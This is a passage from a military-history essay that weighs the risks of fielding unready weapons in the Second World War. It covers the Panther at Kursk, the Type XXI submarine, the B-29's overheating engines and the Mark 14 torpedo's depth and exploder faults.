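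Replacing the T-34 with a better design was riskier. Before the invasion, the army had a design for a successor, the T-34M, with a five-man crew, a cupola for the commander and a new transmission and suspension (Tank Archives (2013)). Factories never built it. Retooling for it in late 1941, when the largest plant was reassembling its machinery outdoors, would have meant months with very few tanks while the Germans were near Moscow, so accepting rough T-34s that winter was plainly right.

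The Soviet government instead improved the tank it was already making. It added a five-speed gearbox, although not at every factory at once, and then the three-man turret of the T-34-85, which freed the commander from aiming the gun. The T-44, a real successor, arrived in 1944, but the army accepted it only conditionally, and one early version failed its trials because its armour was too weak. The government assigned the T-44 to a backup factory, which built 1,823 (Tank Archives (2021)), and kept the main plants on the T-34-85. Germany had put a more advanced tank, the Panther, into battle in 1943, and many of the first ones broke down.

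## The Panther tank and the Type XXI submarine: German bets on unready designs

Germany turned to new designs before engineers had got them to work, a risk the Soviet government had avoided with the T-34M. In July 1943 the German army sent 200 new Panther tanks into the battle of Kursk, and six days later only ten were fit to fight. That August the navy told its shipyards to switch to the Type XXI, a fast submarine that existed only on paper. Germany was losing the war by then, which may have given it better reasons to bet on an unready weapon than a winning side would have had.

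### Fourteen months from proposal to battle

German manufacturers received guidelines for a new medium tank in November 1941, after the army had encountered the T-34. *Panthers at Kursk 1943* (Mike's Research, 2019), a hobby historian's account, gives the timetable that followed. MAN and Daimler-Benz submitted designs in May 1942, and MAN won. It delivered a prototype for acceptance trials at the end of the year, and series production began in January 1943, so development and production overlapped heavily.

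Weapons and Warfare reports that the engines of the first Panthers overheated and that their bearings and connecting rods failed. Petrol leaked from the fuel pump or carburettor and caught fire. The most common breakdowns, and the hardest to repair, were in the transmission and the final drives, the gears that turn the tracks. The Panther weighed about 45 tons, a heavy load for those gears. Mike's Research says the transmission was too weak for mud.

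In April and May 1943 the army sent every Panther back for rebuilding. So many faults remained that it began another round in June. These retrofits took up months when the crews should have been learning to use their tanks. The crews trained at first on the older Panzer IV, then practised with Panthers only in small platoons. To keep the tank secret, the army banned written notes, so the crews had to memorise their instructions. The regiment travelled east without a commander, and its crews had no chance to test radio contact between tanks before the attack.

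### Did the Panther delay the attack on Kursk?

The Soviet front bulged westward around Kursk, and the Germans planned to cut off the bulge by attacking its base from the north and south. Hitler postponed the attack from early May to June, and then to 5 July. Many writers say he was waiting for the Panther. If so, relying on the tank led to a two-month delay as well as the breakdowns.

The records suggest that waiting for the Panther was only one of several reasons for delaying the Kursk offensive. *Why Did the German Offensive on Kursk Not Take Place in May* (Zamulin, 2024) uses a German war diary to reconstruct Hitler's conference in Munich on 4 May. General Walter Model, whose Ninth Army was to attack from the north, had shown Hitler aerial photographs of Soviet defences said to be 20 km deep. Hitler doubted that infantry could break through them without many more tanks. According to the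 diary, he wanted to wait for equipment that included heavy Tiger tanks, Ferdinand tank destroyers and extra protection for Panzer IVs, but not Panthers. Field Marshal Erich von Manstein's memoirs do list Panthers among the awaited equipment, and the army had promised 200 of them to Model.

Model's army was too weak in May. Its six armoured divisions had 231 tanks in total, while a single division at full strength should have had 168. By July the army had 522 tanks, none of them Panthers. All 200 Panthers went to the southern attack, where they made up about a fifth of the 1,016 tanks.

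Several generals warned Hitler that waiting would help the enemy more than Germany. Kurt Zeitzler, the army's chief of staff, said the Soviets would use the time to strengthen their defences, and that the new equipment would probably be late because it usually was. Manstein doubted that German reinforcements could make up for Soviet ones. Industry had already missed its delivery plan for the Panther, and none were ready to leave for the front.

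Soviet figures support the generals. They appear in *Would an earlier Kursk have made a difference*, a forum discussion that quotes an archival study at length. In early May the Soviet forces in the northern half of the bulge had 712 tanks and self-propelled guns, 40 per cent of their 5 July total. In mid-May those in the southern half had 1,380, or 76 per cent. Together they must have gained about 1,500 by the time the Germans attacked, more than seven for every Panther. An army in the path of the southern attack laid 83 per cent of its 90,000 anti-tank mines from 5 May onwards, while the Germans waited for the Panthers. Mines disabled some of those tanks during the attack.

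The attack would probably have failed in May as well, though the delay strengthened the defenders more than the attackers. The archival study rejects the idea that Germany would have won in May, and in a passage quoted by the blogger Padre Steve, the historians David Glantz and Jonathan House find "absolutely no basis" for it. One member of the forum disagrees and calculates that the Soviets would have lost more than two and a half times as many men in a May attack as they did in the real battle. But he assumes that the Germans would have had as many men in May as in July, and he leaves out how few tanks Model had.

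### How many Panthers could fight

The Panthers were in trouble from the first morning. They reached a wide, flooded ravine surrounded by mines and barbed wire. The division they were supporting had decided to cross elsewhere but had not told them, and the leading companies got stuck in the mud under Soviet artillery fire.

*Appendix II* (2021), part of a landmine study by the Dupuy Institute, an American research organisation, calls the records of the regiment's losses confusing. The table combines the appendix's figures with those from Mike's Research.

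| Date in July 1943 | Panthers fit for action | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 4 July | 200 | Dupuy Institute |
| 5 July, in the attack | 184 | Mike's Research |
| 6 July, morning | 166 | Mike's Research |
| 6 July, evening | 40 | Dupuy Institute |
| 7 July, evening | 20 | Mike's Research |
| 10 July, evening | 10 | both |
| 11 July, evening | 38 | Mike's Research |
| 14 July, morning | 36 | Mike's Research |
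| 14 July, evening | 20 | Mike's Research |
| 21 July | 41 | Mike's Research |

The number of working Panthers fell most steeply on 6 July, and that fall is the hardest to explain. Mike's Research puts the day's combat losses at 37, which should have left about 130 tanks, yet the Dupuy Institute gives only 40 that evening. Breakdowns may account for many of the missing 90, but the two figures come from different reports.

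The regiment's own report breaks down the numbers more clearly for the evening of 10 July. Gunfire had destroyed 23 Panthers, and two more had burned out on the march to the front. Another 100 were in the workshops, 56 damaged by guns or mines and 44 with technical problems. A further 65 had left the repair shops or were about to, and nobody recorded what had been wrong with them. The other ten were still in action.

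By this count, the enemy had put at least 79 Panthers out of action and mechanical trouble at least 46. Depending on how many of the 65 unexplained cases were breakdowns, mechanical faults accounted for between 24 and 58 per cent of the 190 tanks that were not fighting. A quartermaster's report of the same date attributes 54 of 76 losses to mechanical failure, but the Dupuy Institute considers that report incomplete. All of these figures are too low to support the popular belief that nearly all the Panthers simply broke down.

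Most of the losses were temporary. The Dupuy Institute's *German Damaged versus Destroyed Tanks at Kursk* (2018) counts 42 Panthers destroyed and 188 damaged during July. The destroyed share is close to the 20 per cent that the historian Niklas Zetterling gives for German tanks generally. Mechanics repaired up to 25 Panthers a day. But towing one took three heavy half-tracks, and the regiment began with 19, enough to move six tanks at a time.

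Some of the damage also came from how commanders used the tanks. Colonel Karl Decker, the Panther brigade's commander, complained that a colonel who took over from him had driven the tanks into mines and exposed their thin side armour. Decker was defending his own record, but the confusion at the ravine makes his complaint believable. He also wrote that the regiment had destroyed 263 Soviet tanks and its guns could knock out a T-34 at 1,500 to 2,000 metres.

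### Panzer IVs instead of Panthers

The obvious alternative was to fight with more Panzer IVs, and the same battle allows a rough comparison. Mike's Research lists 51 Panzer IVs attacking beside the Panthers on 5 July and 24 running on the morning of 14 July, or 47 per cent of the original number. The Panthers fell from 184 to 36, or 20 per cent of the original number. At those rates, a starting force of about 77 Panzer IVs would have had as many tanks running on 14 July as the 184 Panthers did.

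The comparison is weak because it depends on a few dozen tanks from one division and changes with the date. On the morning of 6 July, only 21 of the 51 Panzer IVs were in action, compared with 166 Panthers. A running Panther was worth more than a running Panzer IV because of its gun, but it would have had to be worth more than twice as much to make up for how few were running by mid-July. Panzer IVs would also have needed no rebuilding, and their crews would have known them better.

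The Panther's later record justifies the design much more than it justifies using the tank at Kursk. Later versions were more reliable, German factories built about 6,000 Panthers, and the French army kept some in service until 1952. Hitler could have kept producing the tank in 1943 without sending it into battle that July. Zamulin relates that General Heinz Guderian, the inspector of armoured troops, asked Hitler in May why he wanted to attack in the east at all that year. Hitler replied that thinking about the attack made him feel sick and that he had not yet decided.

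Holding the Panthers back would have given mechanics time to fix them and crews time to learn to use them. The army would have given up the use of 200 tanks in July, but for most of the battle it could use far fewer than that. Early fielding did reveal faults that trials might have missed, but a company or two of Panthers could have revealed many of them while putting far fewer tanks at risk.

### A submarine built by steel firms

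The German navy had a stronger reason to abandon its existing weapon. The Allies sank 43 German submarines in May 1943, according to *Innovation for Its Own Sake* (Jones, 2014), a study of the Type XXI. The standard boat, the Type VII, had to spend most of its time on the surface, where Allied radar and aircraft could find it. If it dived to escape, it was too slow to keep up with the convoy.

The Type XXI was designed to fight submerged. It grew out of an experimental submarine with an unusual engine that needed a huge fuel tank. In November 1942 engineers realised that they could fill that space with ordinary batteries, three times as many as in the Type IX. The new boat could then travel underwater at 18 knots for an hour and a half, or creep along quietly at five knots for 60 hours. Admiral Karl Dönitz, the head of the navy, showed the design to Hitler on 8 July 1943, and on 13 August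 ordered the yards to switch completely from both older types to the new one.

Officials first estimated that even an accelerated programme would produce the first Type XXI boats only in late 1944, with series production from March 1945. At the usual pace of development, the type could not have joined the fleet before 1946. To save time, Dönitz handed control of naval shipbuilding to the armaments minister, Albert Speer. Speer appointed Otto Merker, an engineer who had made cars and fire engines. Merker divided the submarine into eight sections weighing 70 to 130 tons each. Inland steel firms would build the sections, and barges would carry them to three shipyards for assembly.

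American yards were already building Liberty ships from large sections, but a submarine's hull has to withstand water pressure at depth, so it allows much less error. Many of the German firms had never done such precise work. NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, lists about 32 firms making hull sections and another 16 at the next stage.

Firms received the first orders for Type XXI batteries and hull sections in the autumn of 1943, but the construction drawings were not finished until 8 December, according to Weapons and Warfare. The navy never built a prototype. According to *Effect of the loss of the Atlantic bases* (Weapons and Warfare), the navy ordered 360 boats from German yards, and if the design had failed, material for 180 to 200 of them would have become scrap.

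Merker's yards launched the first boat on 19 April 1944, in time for Hitler's birthday the next day. It leaked so badly that it needed pontoons to stay afloat, and it went straight into dry dock after the ceremony. Some hull sections reached the shipyards up to three centimetres out of true, so workers had to take them apart and rebuild them on the slipways. Pressure tests exposed weld defects that could have killed a crew. Jones writes that the yards had overcome these problems by the autumn, but the early boats also had defective engine superchargers, steering and torpedo-loading gear.

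German yards had produced about 80 Type XXI boats by the end of 1944, but none was fit for action when the navy received it. Only two, U-2511 and U-3008, went on a war patrol before Germany surrendered. Neither sank a ship and, according to The National Interest's *The Strange Tale of Nazi Germany's Super Submarines*, neither fired a torpedo in combat.

Friedrich Schürer, one of the engineers behind the design, had foreseen some of this. In late 1943 he suggested building the first boat by traditional methods so that the navy could gain experience with it. Merker replied that this would take eight months, while his own method would take four. His estimate for the traditional method was reasonable, since the drawings were ready only in December and a prototype built that way would have appeared in about August 1944, months after the first launch. It would have revealed the faulty steering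 and torpedo gear, but not whether sections from dozens of factories would fit together.

Inspectors could have measured each section before it left the factory, which would have caught errors while the firm could still correct them, without causing any delay. The three-centimetre misfits suggest that some firms measured badly or not at all.

### Bombing or bad timing?

Allied bombing is another possible explanation for the failure. Jones calls it easily the greatest obstacle to the production system, because bombers hit the shipyards and installations on the waterfront. The threat of bombing was also one reason the Germans scattered the work inland, which led to some of the misfits. From August 1944, Allied aircraft also mined the Bay of Danzig, where the navy trained its crews, and forced the training to move somewhere less suitable.

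Because of its timing, Allied bombing can explain only some of the Type XXI's problems. Weapons and Warfare says that, apart from this mining, the Allies made no concerted effort against submarine facilities until January 1945. By then the yards had produced about 80 boats that were not ready to fight. Earlier raids undoubtedly delayed the programme, but they did not cause the bad welds or the unfinished design. A US Navy study, *Former German Submarine Type XXI* (U-boat Archive, 1946), found that the Germans had started construction before fully thinking out the design, and that the boat had several shortcomings as a result. It still recommended exploiting the type as fully as possible.

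Bombing also can't explain why the programme began so late. Even if every factory had met the plan, which called for about 30 boats by July 1944, the programme would have missed the invasion Germany most needed to prevent. The Allies landed in Normandy on 6 June, and the crews would still have needed months of training. To have a trained fleet by spring 1944, the navy would have had to start at least a year earlier, before the losses of May 1943 convinced it that the Type VII was obsolete.

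### Type VIIs, or tanks

The change to the Type XXI is easier to defend than the use of the Panther, because the Panzer IV could still fight, while the Type VII worked mechanically but could not do its job. The yards knew how to build Type VIIs and could have delivered more working submarines at once, but sending them against the convoys would mainly have killed more crews.

The older submarines may have had some value even when they sank few ships. *A Hopeless Gambit* (Jones), another essay by the same historian, suggests that the U-boat campaign may have been less of a failure than it looked. The Allies had to keep escorts and aircraft in the Atlantic for as long as submarines were there. A smaller force of Type VIIs could have kept up some of that pressure, but the assignment would have been terrible for their crews and could not have stopped the convoys.

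Germany could also have given the steel to the army. Jones cites an estimate by a senior engineer in the shipbuilding programme that one Type XXI used as much armaments-grade steel as 30 tanks. On that basis, the whole programme used enough steel for about 5,000 tanks. The army would probably have gained fewer, because tanks also need engines, trained crews and fuel, and Allied bombers were attacking Germany's synthetic oil plants. But even a few hundred extra tanks would have been more useful than 80 submarines that could not go to sea.

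The economic historian Adam Tooze, whose book *The Wages of Destruction* Jones sets out to answer, blames the programme's disappointing results on rushing a revolutionary design into mass production without proper testing. He thinks a more gradual approach to production would have done better. Jones replies that the navy had no better option once Germany had decided to go on attacking Allied shipping in the Atlantic. Much of his argument depends on taking that decision as given, and he concedes in a note that there are grounds for thinking Germany should have abandoned the Atlantic or limited itself to harassment.

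### When a losing side should take a long shot

A government facing defeat can reason about weapons like an ice hockey team that is one goal behind in the last minute. The team often replaces its goalkeeper with an extra attacker. The other team is then more likely to score, but losing by two goals is no worse than losing by one.

Suppose a navy has to sink 100 ships a month to avoid losing the war. Its existing submarines will reliably sink 40. A new type has a 10 per cent chance of sinking 120 and a 90 per cent chance of sinking none. If all defeats are equally bad, the navy should choose the new type, because it offers the only chance of avoiding defeat. A navy that simply wanted to sink as many ships as possible on average would keep the existing submarines, since the new type's average is only 12 a month.

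This is the best argument for the Type XXI, but it holds only if a working Type XXI could have turned defeat into something better. Jones doubts that it could. A submarine commander still had to find a convoy from a low tower in North Atlantic weather, and even long lines of submarines often missed large convoys. Finding convoys reliably required long-range aircraft, which the air force would not provide.

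The Allies could also replace lost ships quickly. American deliveries in 1943 were equal to about 150 Liberty ships a month. If Germany had kept 50 Type XXIs on patrol at all times, each would have had to sink three ships a month just to match that output. Germany was therefore very unlikely to win the war at sea by sinking ships faster than the Allies could build them. Fewer sinkings might still have delayed an offensive, because loaded ships were harder to replace than empty ones.

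The Panther had even less chance of changing the result. Another 46 running tanks, or even another 111, would have helped the Germans on 10 July, but the Soviet forces in the bulge had begun the battle with about 3,600 tanks and self-propelled guns and had more in reserve. The long-shot argument also fits Kursk badly because Germany did not have to attack. Unlike the hockey team with only a minute left, it could have stayed on the defensive that summer and kept its new tanks for later.

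The argument also assumes that one defeat is as bad as another. That was nearly true for Hitler, since the Allies had demanded unconditional surrender in January 1943 and Speer recalled him saying that there was no way back. But a longer war would kill more soldiers and civilians. *Naval Warfare Books*, a page of reviews, describes a book about the Type XXI which concludes that an earlier arrival would have delayed Germany's defeat without preventing it. With that delay, the Americans might have considered German cities, instead of Japanese ones, as targets for the atomic bomb.

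## The B-29 bomber: production before the engine was ready

The United States also ordered a complex weapon from drawings. In May 1941 the Army Air Corps told Boeing to prepare to mass-produce the B-29 Superfortress, the long-range bomber that would attack Japan in 1944 and 1945. The prototype first flew sixteen months later. Its engines tended to overheat and catch fire, and engineers were still working on the problem when the first crews went to war.

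### Why the Air Corps ordered a bomber that had not flown

In November 1939, General Henry Arnold, the chief of the Air Corps, asked for permission to develop a four-engined bomber that could attack targets 2,000 miles away. Boeing's design had remote-controlled gun turrets and a pressurised cabin, which let the crew breathe normally at high altitude. The bomber could weigh up to 135,000 pounds, and planners estimated that it could fly 3,500 miles with four tons of bombs.

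The Air Corps normally tested an aircraft thoroughly before buying it. With an earlier Boeing bomber, the B-17, it had waited six months after the first successful test flight to order thirteen, and the first took another year to arrive. Arnold estimated that this procedure would not produce a B-29 before 1945. According to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the official history, the Air Corps therefore approved the B-29 on the basis of blueprints and a wooden mock-up, a decision people called "the three-billion-dollar gamble". When the prototype took off on 21 September 1942, 1,664 B-29s were already on order.

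The B-29 also threatened to disrupt the production of other aircraft that the Air Corps urgently needed. As partial insurance in case the B-29 failed, the Air Corps had the Consolidated company develop a similar bomber, the B-32. But the B-32 used the same engine, so it offered no protection if the engine failed. Its first prototype crashed in May 1943, and only a few B-32s reached combat, in the last days of the war.

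### How the engine overheated

Two earlier giant bombers, the XB-15 and XB-19, had failed largely because they lacked power. The B-29's engine, the Wright R-3350, was designed to produce 2,200 horsepower from 18 air-cooled cylinders in two rings, one behind the other. Air entering at the front had to cool the first ring and then the second. According to Curious Droid, a popular technology site, the rear cylinders overheated because there was too little space around the baffles, the metal plates that guided air past them.

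The danger was greatest during take-off and climb, when the engines ran at high power but the aircraft moved slowly, so less air flowed over the cylinders. Hot weather made this worse. Excess heat could damage the valves, and a failing engine could catch fire. The crankcase contained magnesium, which burns very hot, so a fire that reached it could quickly weaken the wing. Extra weight added to the strain, as the aircraft had to carry 20,000 pounds more armament than its designers had intended, according to NASA's *Boeing B–29 Superfortress at the Aircraft Engine Research Laboratory*.

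Wright, the engine's maker, had also neglected it. The company had built fewer than 100 R-3350s by the end of 1939, and the cooling problems lasted for the next four years, according to King Air Magazine (2016). Meanwhile, Wright was developing the 42-cylinder Tornado, which took engineers away from the R-3350, according to HistoryNet. Boyne, in *The B-29's Battle of Kansas* (2012), criticises Wright's parent company for neglecting the engine's testing and development.

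This neglect is harder to excuse than the early order for the aircraft. Wright had first run an R-3350 in 1937, and the Air Corps ordered B-29 prototypes in September 1940. For the next two years, while Boeing designed and built the aircraft, Wright could have tested the engine intensively on the ground without delaying the first flight. Assigning more engineers to the R-3350 would have left fewer for the Tornado, but only the R-3350 was needed for a bomber the Air Corps had already ordered.

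Several engines failed early in the flight tests. On 18 February 1943 the second prototype caught fire and crashed into a factory in Seattle, killing the test pilot Eddie Allen, ten engineers and, according to the official history, about twenty workers. Kirtland Air Force Base's *A case study in modernization* gives a total of 17 deaths. The crash killed Boeing's most experienced B-29 staff and delayed the programme several months while engineers reduced the fire hazards. The third prototype made eight successful flights in June, and the first production aircraft left the factory in July.

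### Finished aircraft that could not fight

Tests and combat experience with other bombers kept leading to changes in the B-29, and stopping the assembly line for each one would have reduced production by many aircraft. The Army Air Forces (formerly the Air Corps) let the factories keep building to an outdated design and sent the finished aircraft to modification centres, where mechanics installed new equipment and corrected faults.

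Modifying aircraft after assembly works well when the changes are few. The B-29 needed so many that completed aircraft queued at the modification centres, where a change of gun turret alone took weeks. Unlike a Liberty ship, which could carry cargo while it waited for its crack-stopping slots, an unmodified B-29 was not fit for combat.

After the Seattle crash Arnold put Brigadier General Kenneth Wolfe in charge of production, testing and training. Wolfe planned to test the aircraft and train the crews at the same time, and in October 1943 he expected to have 150 aircraft and 300 crews by 1 March 1944. But delays in modifying the aircraft left his crews with very few B-29s to fly. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* records only one B-29 for every twelve crews in late November. A month later, the average crew had flown a B-29 for 18 hours, including half an hour in formation. The crews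 had practised mostly in B-17s and in smaller B-26s.

By the start of 1944, factories had built 97 B-29s, but only 16 were ready for combat, according to *Boeing B-29 Superfortress*, a page on a hobby site. On 9 March, Arnold visited Kansas, where the bombers were gathering, and asked how many could leave the next day. He was told "None", according to the Kansas Historical Society's *The Battle of Kansas*. Edwards Air Force Base quotes him as calling the situation a "disgrace to the Army Air Force".

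Arnold's staff told suppliers to put B-29 parts before all other work. Mechanics worked outdoors at four airfields in the Kansas winter, partly because the aircraft had overwhelmed the modification centres. According to King Air Magazine, they also fitted the R-3350-23A, a version of the engine with more durable valves and better lubrication. The first B-29 landed in India in early April, about when Wolfe had hoped to begin bombing. By early June, Wolfe had 112 B-29s ready for the first raid.

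The official production figures were therefore a poor guide to progress. The 81 unready bombers counted at New Year had used engines, metal and labour, but they could not attack Japan, and most could not be used for training. If Boeing had slowed the line for a few weeks to make the most important changes in the factory, the Army Air Forces might have had just as many usable bombers by March, without mechanics having to do the work in the snow.

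### Breakdowns and losses in service

The early raids show how unreliable the B-29 still was. The table lists five of them, all flown from India or China, with figures from *The Army Air Forces in World War II* and a later chapter of the same history.

| Raid, 1944 | Bombers that took off | Bombed the main target | Bombers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangkok, 5 June | 98 | 79% | 5 |
| Yawata, Japan, 15 June | 68 | 69% | 5 |
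| Okayama, Formosa, 14 October | 130 | 80% | 2 |
| Omura, Japan, 25 October | 78 | 76% | 2 |
| Omura, Japan, 11 November | 96 | 30% | 5 |

On each of the first two raids, about one bomber in seven turned back or jettisoned its bombs early, and where a cause was recorded, it was usually mechanical. Only one of the ten bombers lost was destroyed by the enemy, when Japanese aircraft hit it on the ground in China after engine trouble had forced it to land. Others crashed on take-off, ran out of fuel or came down in the sea. One of the ditched aircraft had a faulty fuel-transfer system, a common problem in B-29s at that time. Two more B-29s crashed on flights connected with the Yawata raid, one flying to the Chinese bases and the other flying to photograph the damage.

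The loss rate fell from 6 per cent on the two June raids to about 2 per cent on the two October raids in the table. It rose again on 11 November, when the remains of a typhoon scattered the bombers. Few of them bombed Omura that day, partly because commanders had tried to redirect them to Nanking.

Losses also fell among the B-29s that began bombing Japan from the Mariana Islands that month. At first they attacked from about 30,000 feet, and 3.6 per cent of the aircraft on each mission did not return, according to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (Pacific War)* (1946). On 9 March 1945 they began bombing cities at night from an average of 7,000 feet, and over the next ten days they lost 22 aircraft in 1,595 sorties, or 1.4 per cent. A bomber's chance of surviving 30 missions was about one in three at the earlier rate and about two in three at the later rate.

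Reduced strain on the engines was only part of the reason for this improvement. According to the Survey, flying lower strained them less and so reduced operating losses, but Japanese night defences were also weak. AVweb's *How Dodge Built Bomber Engines* describes cooling problems that had persisted through testing, and changing tactics could not remove their causes.

### Was the early order justified?

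A six-month delay to the whole programme would have moved the first raid from the Marianas from late November 1944 to late May 1945, less than three months before Japan surrendered in mid-August. The bombers actually dropped only 7,180 tons in the first three and a half months of the campaign, out of the 147,000 tons that B-29s dropped on Japan in total. If a later campaign had built up at the same pace, they would have dropped less than 5 per cent of that total. Waiting for the prototype to fly before giving approval could have delayed the programme by sixteen months, which would have put the first raid in March 1946, after the war had ended.

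This probably overstates the delay a cautious order would have caused. After Pearl Harbor, officials would surely have hurried, and a later B-29 might have spent less time waiting for modifications. But some of the delay would have remained, because factories needed buildings, tools and trained workers before they could build such a large aircraft.

The first production B-29 appeared ten months after the prototype's first flight. If the prototypes had shown that the design was hopeless, the government could have cancelled most of its early order, losing the money it had spent on preparations. The B-29 order was much less risky than the Type XXI programme, in which German firms were making hull sections before anyone had built a complete boat.

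The decision also looks sound given what officials knew in 1941. They feared that Britain might fall and wanted a bomber that could defend the Americas or attack Germany. Even with the early order, the B-29 came too late for the war against Germany, but it proved useful against Japan. The Air Corps had little idea where the next war would take place, so it had good reason to pay for a weapon that could reach distant targets in any theatre.

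### The rush to bases in China

President Roosevelt wanted to encourage China by bombing Japan as soon as possible. The United States had not yet captured the Marianas, and the only suitable airfields its forces could use within reach of Japan were in China. Wolfe planned to keep the bombers in India and refuel them at forward bases around Chengtu, in western China.

Almost everything the forward bases needed had to come by air over the Himalayas, and the B-29s carried much of it themselves. Wolfe expected to fly three transport trips for every bombing sortie. By mid-May 1944 the bombers had flown 2,867 hours in the theatre, 2,378 of them hauling supplies and only 439 in training, less than two hours for each crew. In almost ten months, the command flew 3,058 combat sorties, compared with 5,353 by the US Eighth Air Force in a similar period at the start of its campaign in Europe.

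From June 1944 to January 1945, B-29s based in China dropped about 800 tons of bombs on Japan, or half of one per cent of the B-29 total. The Strategic Bombing Survey concluded that the results of the raids from China "did not warrant the diversion of effort entailed". It found that the raids had damaged Manchurian steel plants more than aerial photographs had suggested, but thought that the Fourteenth Air Force, which was already fighting in China, would have made better use of the fuel against Japanese troops and shipping.

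A six-month delay would therefore have done little military harm. It would have moved the first raids to December 1944, when the Marianas had bases that ships could supply. The Allies would have given up some useful attacks, such as the October raids that wrecked an aircraft repair depot at Okayama, and Roosevelt would have broken another promise to China. The Army Air Forces would have gained time to finish the aircraft and train the crews.

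The best argument for sending the B-29 into combat early is that people learned things there that they could not learn from tests. Many officers at headquarters regarded the whole China campaign as a trial run for the Marianas. Crews learned how the engine behaved in tropical heat and on long flights over mountains. The Bangkok raid set off at dawn because high ground temperatures endangered the engines. Before that raid, testers at a base in Florida flew a simulated version of it. Wolfe's staff ignored the results where they conflicted with what crews had found in India, and sent the bombers out with more fuel and fewer bombs than the testers recommended.

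The fall in losses between June and October fits this argument, but other changes could also explain it. The command had more supplies and a new leader, General Curtis LeMay. The proportion of bombers reaching the main target had hardly changed. Some of the most important work on the engine also took place far from the fighting, in Cleveland, where government researchers ran full-scale R-3350s on the ground. NASA's *B-29 Superfortress Engine in the Altitude Wind Tunnel* calls solving the cooling problem one of the laboratory's key wartime contributions. NASA is describing its own predecessor's work, but if it is right, engineers did not need a campaign in China to solve the B-29's most dangerous fault.

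Crews did not need to fly from Chengtu even to gain the experience that only combat could provide. The Survey suggested that they could have gained it by attacking targets farther from Japan, from bases that were easier to supply. The command did this several times, attacking Bangkok, Rangoon and Singapore from India without using any of the fuel stored in China. In October 1943 General George Kenney, who commanded the Fifth Air Force in the south-west Pacific, had also proposed using B-29s from Australia against Japanese oil installations and shipping.

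Arnold's staff therefore had a better military option at the time, and they knew the weaknesses of the one they chose. Wolfe had pointed out that his supply system would be inefficient, and neither Washington nor the American commander in China expected a decisive blow from Chengtu. The rush made sense only if a few early raids would greatly improve Chinese morale. Roosevelt was not sure that this required the B-29. "I do not see why we have to use B-29's," he wrote that October. Arnold replied that no other bomber could reach Japan.

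### Operations from the Marianas

By November 1944 the Army Air Forces had bombers, crews and island bases within range of Tokyo, but the engines were still unreliable. Suppose Arnold had kept the B-29s out of combat for another six months while factories went on building them, and had then started in late May 1945 at the rate the force had actually reached by then. He would have given up roughly 60,000 tons of bombs, about two-fifths of the total. This estimate assumes that monthly tonnage rose steadily between March and July and, generously, that untested crews would have performed as well as experienced ones.

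Waiting might not have made the bombers much safer. Commanders switched to low-level night attacks, which needed no new aircraft, after three and a half months of disappointing results from high altitude. In that time, fewer than 10 per cent of the bombs had hit their target areas. Trying low-level attacks earlier might have saved engines and crews, which would have been a better response to the losses than stopping the campaign.

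How much a delay would have mattered also depends on what the bombing achieved. *Hitting Home*, a US Air Force pamphlet, says that the bombing contributed "very heavily" to Japan's decision to surrender. The Strategic Bombing Survey estimated that the loss of imports alone would have left Japanese war production 40 to 50 per cent below its 1944 peak by August 1945, even without any bombing of cities or industry. But B-29s also contributed to the blockade that cut off imports. From April 1945, the mines they dropped in Japanese waters accounted for half of all the ships sunk or damaged.

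People still dispute whether burning Japanese cities was morally justified, and those who think it was not will count much of the bomb tonnage as a harm instead of a benefit.

If the blockade would have forced Japan to surrender at about the same time anyway, six months of repairs and training could have saved many aircrew with little harm to the war effort. Commanders in November 1944 could not count on such a surrender. They were preparing to invade Japan a year later and expected every month of bombing to weaken the army defending it.

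## The Mark 14 torpedo: a defect that bought no time

The Army Air Forces accepted the B-29's faults to get the bomber sooner, but the US Navy gained no time from the faults in the Mark 14, the torpedo that its newer submarines took to war in December 1941. By 1926, engineers at the Navy's torpedo station in Newport, Rhode Island, had a working model of the torpedo's most troublesome part, the exploder that sets off the warhead. They then had fifteen years of peace to test it, yet the Navy still needed about 21 months of war to find and correct three serious faults in the torpedo.

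### Why the torpedoes failed

The Mark 14 ran about ten feet deeper than the crew had set it, so it often passed harmlessly under the target. A history of American torpedoes from the Naval Submarine League gives two causes. The live warhead was heavier than the head used in tests, which made the torpedo sink lower. The depth gear also sensed water pressure through an opening in the tapering tail, where water flowing past a fast torpedo lowers the pressure. The gear therefore measured the depth as too shallow and steered the torpedo down.

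The pressure error grows with the square of the speed, so it was almost twice as large at 46 knots as at 33. At 45 knots, the flow raises the pressure at the nose by the equivalent of 88 feet of extra depth. Even a modest drop in pressure at the tail could therefore put the torpedo several feet too deep. Engineers who lowered the depth gear into a tank of still water would have seen no error.

The magnetic part of the Mark 6 exploder was supposed to fire the warhead underneath a ship, where warships have no armour. A steel hull distorts the earth's magnetic field. As the torpedo approached, the change in the field's horizontal part produced a voltage in a coil, which released the firing pin. This worked best where the field slopes steeply, because the horizontal part then changes fastest almost directly below the keel. The slope is about 60 degrees at Newport but close to zero near the magnetic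 equator, and much of the Pacific war took place at low latitudes. There the exploder could fire too early or not at all.

The exploder also had a contact mechanism, which was supposed to fire the warhead when the torpedo hit a hull. Its firing pin moved at right angles to the torpedo's course. In a square hit, the sudden stop could bend the guides that the pin moved along, so that it jammed or missed the percussion cap. The mechanism had worked well in a 33.5-knot torpedo, but at 46.3 knots the forces were almost twice as large:

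(46.3 ÷ 33.5)² = 1.91

A glancing hit put less strain on the guides, so a captain who aimed perfectly was more likely to get a dud than one whose torpedo struck at an angle.

### How each fault hid the next

While the torpedoes ran too deep, few struck a hull, so captains had little evidence about the contact mechanism. The Navy could also blame the magnetic exploder's failures on deep running rather than on a flaw in the exploder itself, since it could hardly detect a ship too far above it. *Torpedoes*, a chapter of the official history of the Bureau of Ordnance, the Navy's weapons bureau, adds that the Bureau had advised captains to aim ten feet below the keel. With the hidden depth error, the torpedo passed about twenty feet below it.

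Sometimes the faults cancelled out. A torpedo aimed at a ship's side might run underneath, where the magnetic exploder would set it off. The blast would still damage the ship, so the captain would naturally report a success.

Once crews corrected the depth, more torpedoes approached ships at hull depth, and many exploded up to 50 feet short. Through a periscope this could look like a hit. Submariners thought about 10 per cent of their torpedoes exploded early, while the Bureau estimated from their combat reports that no more than 2 per cent did. The number of duds became obvious only after the Navy switched off the magnetic part of the exploder.

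### Two live shots in fifteen years

On 8 May 1926 the Navy sank an old submarine with a torpedo that carried the new magnetic exploder. The official history calls this the first shot, but The Submarine Review's *A New Perspective* describes two shots, one of which ran under the target without exploding. *Mark XIV Torpedo Case Study* (Matthews, 2011) also reports two shots and one failure. The Navy did not fire another live torpedo with the magnetic exploder at a target before the war.

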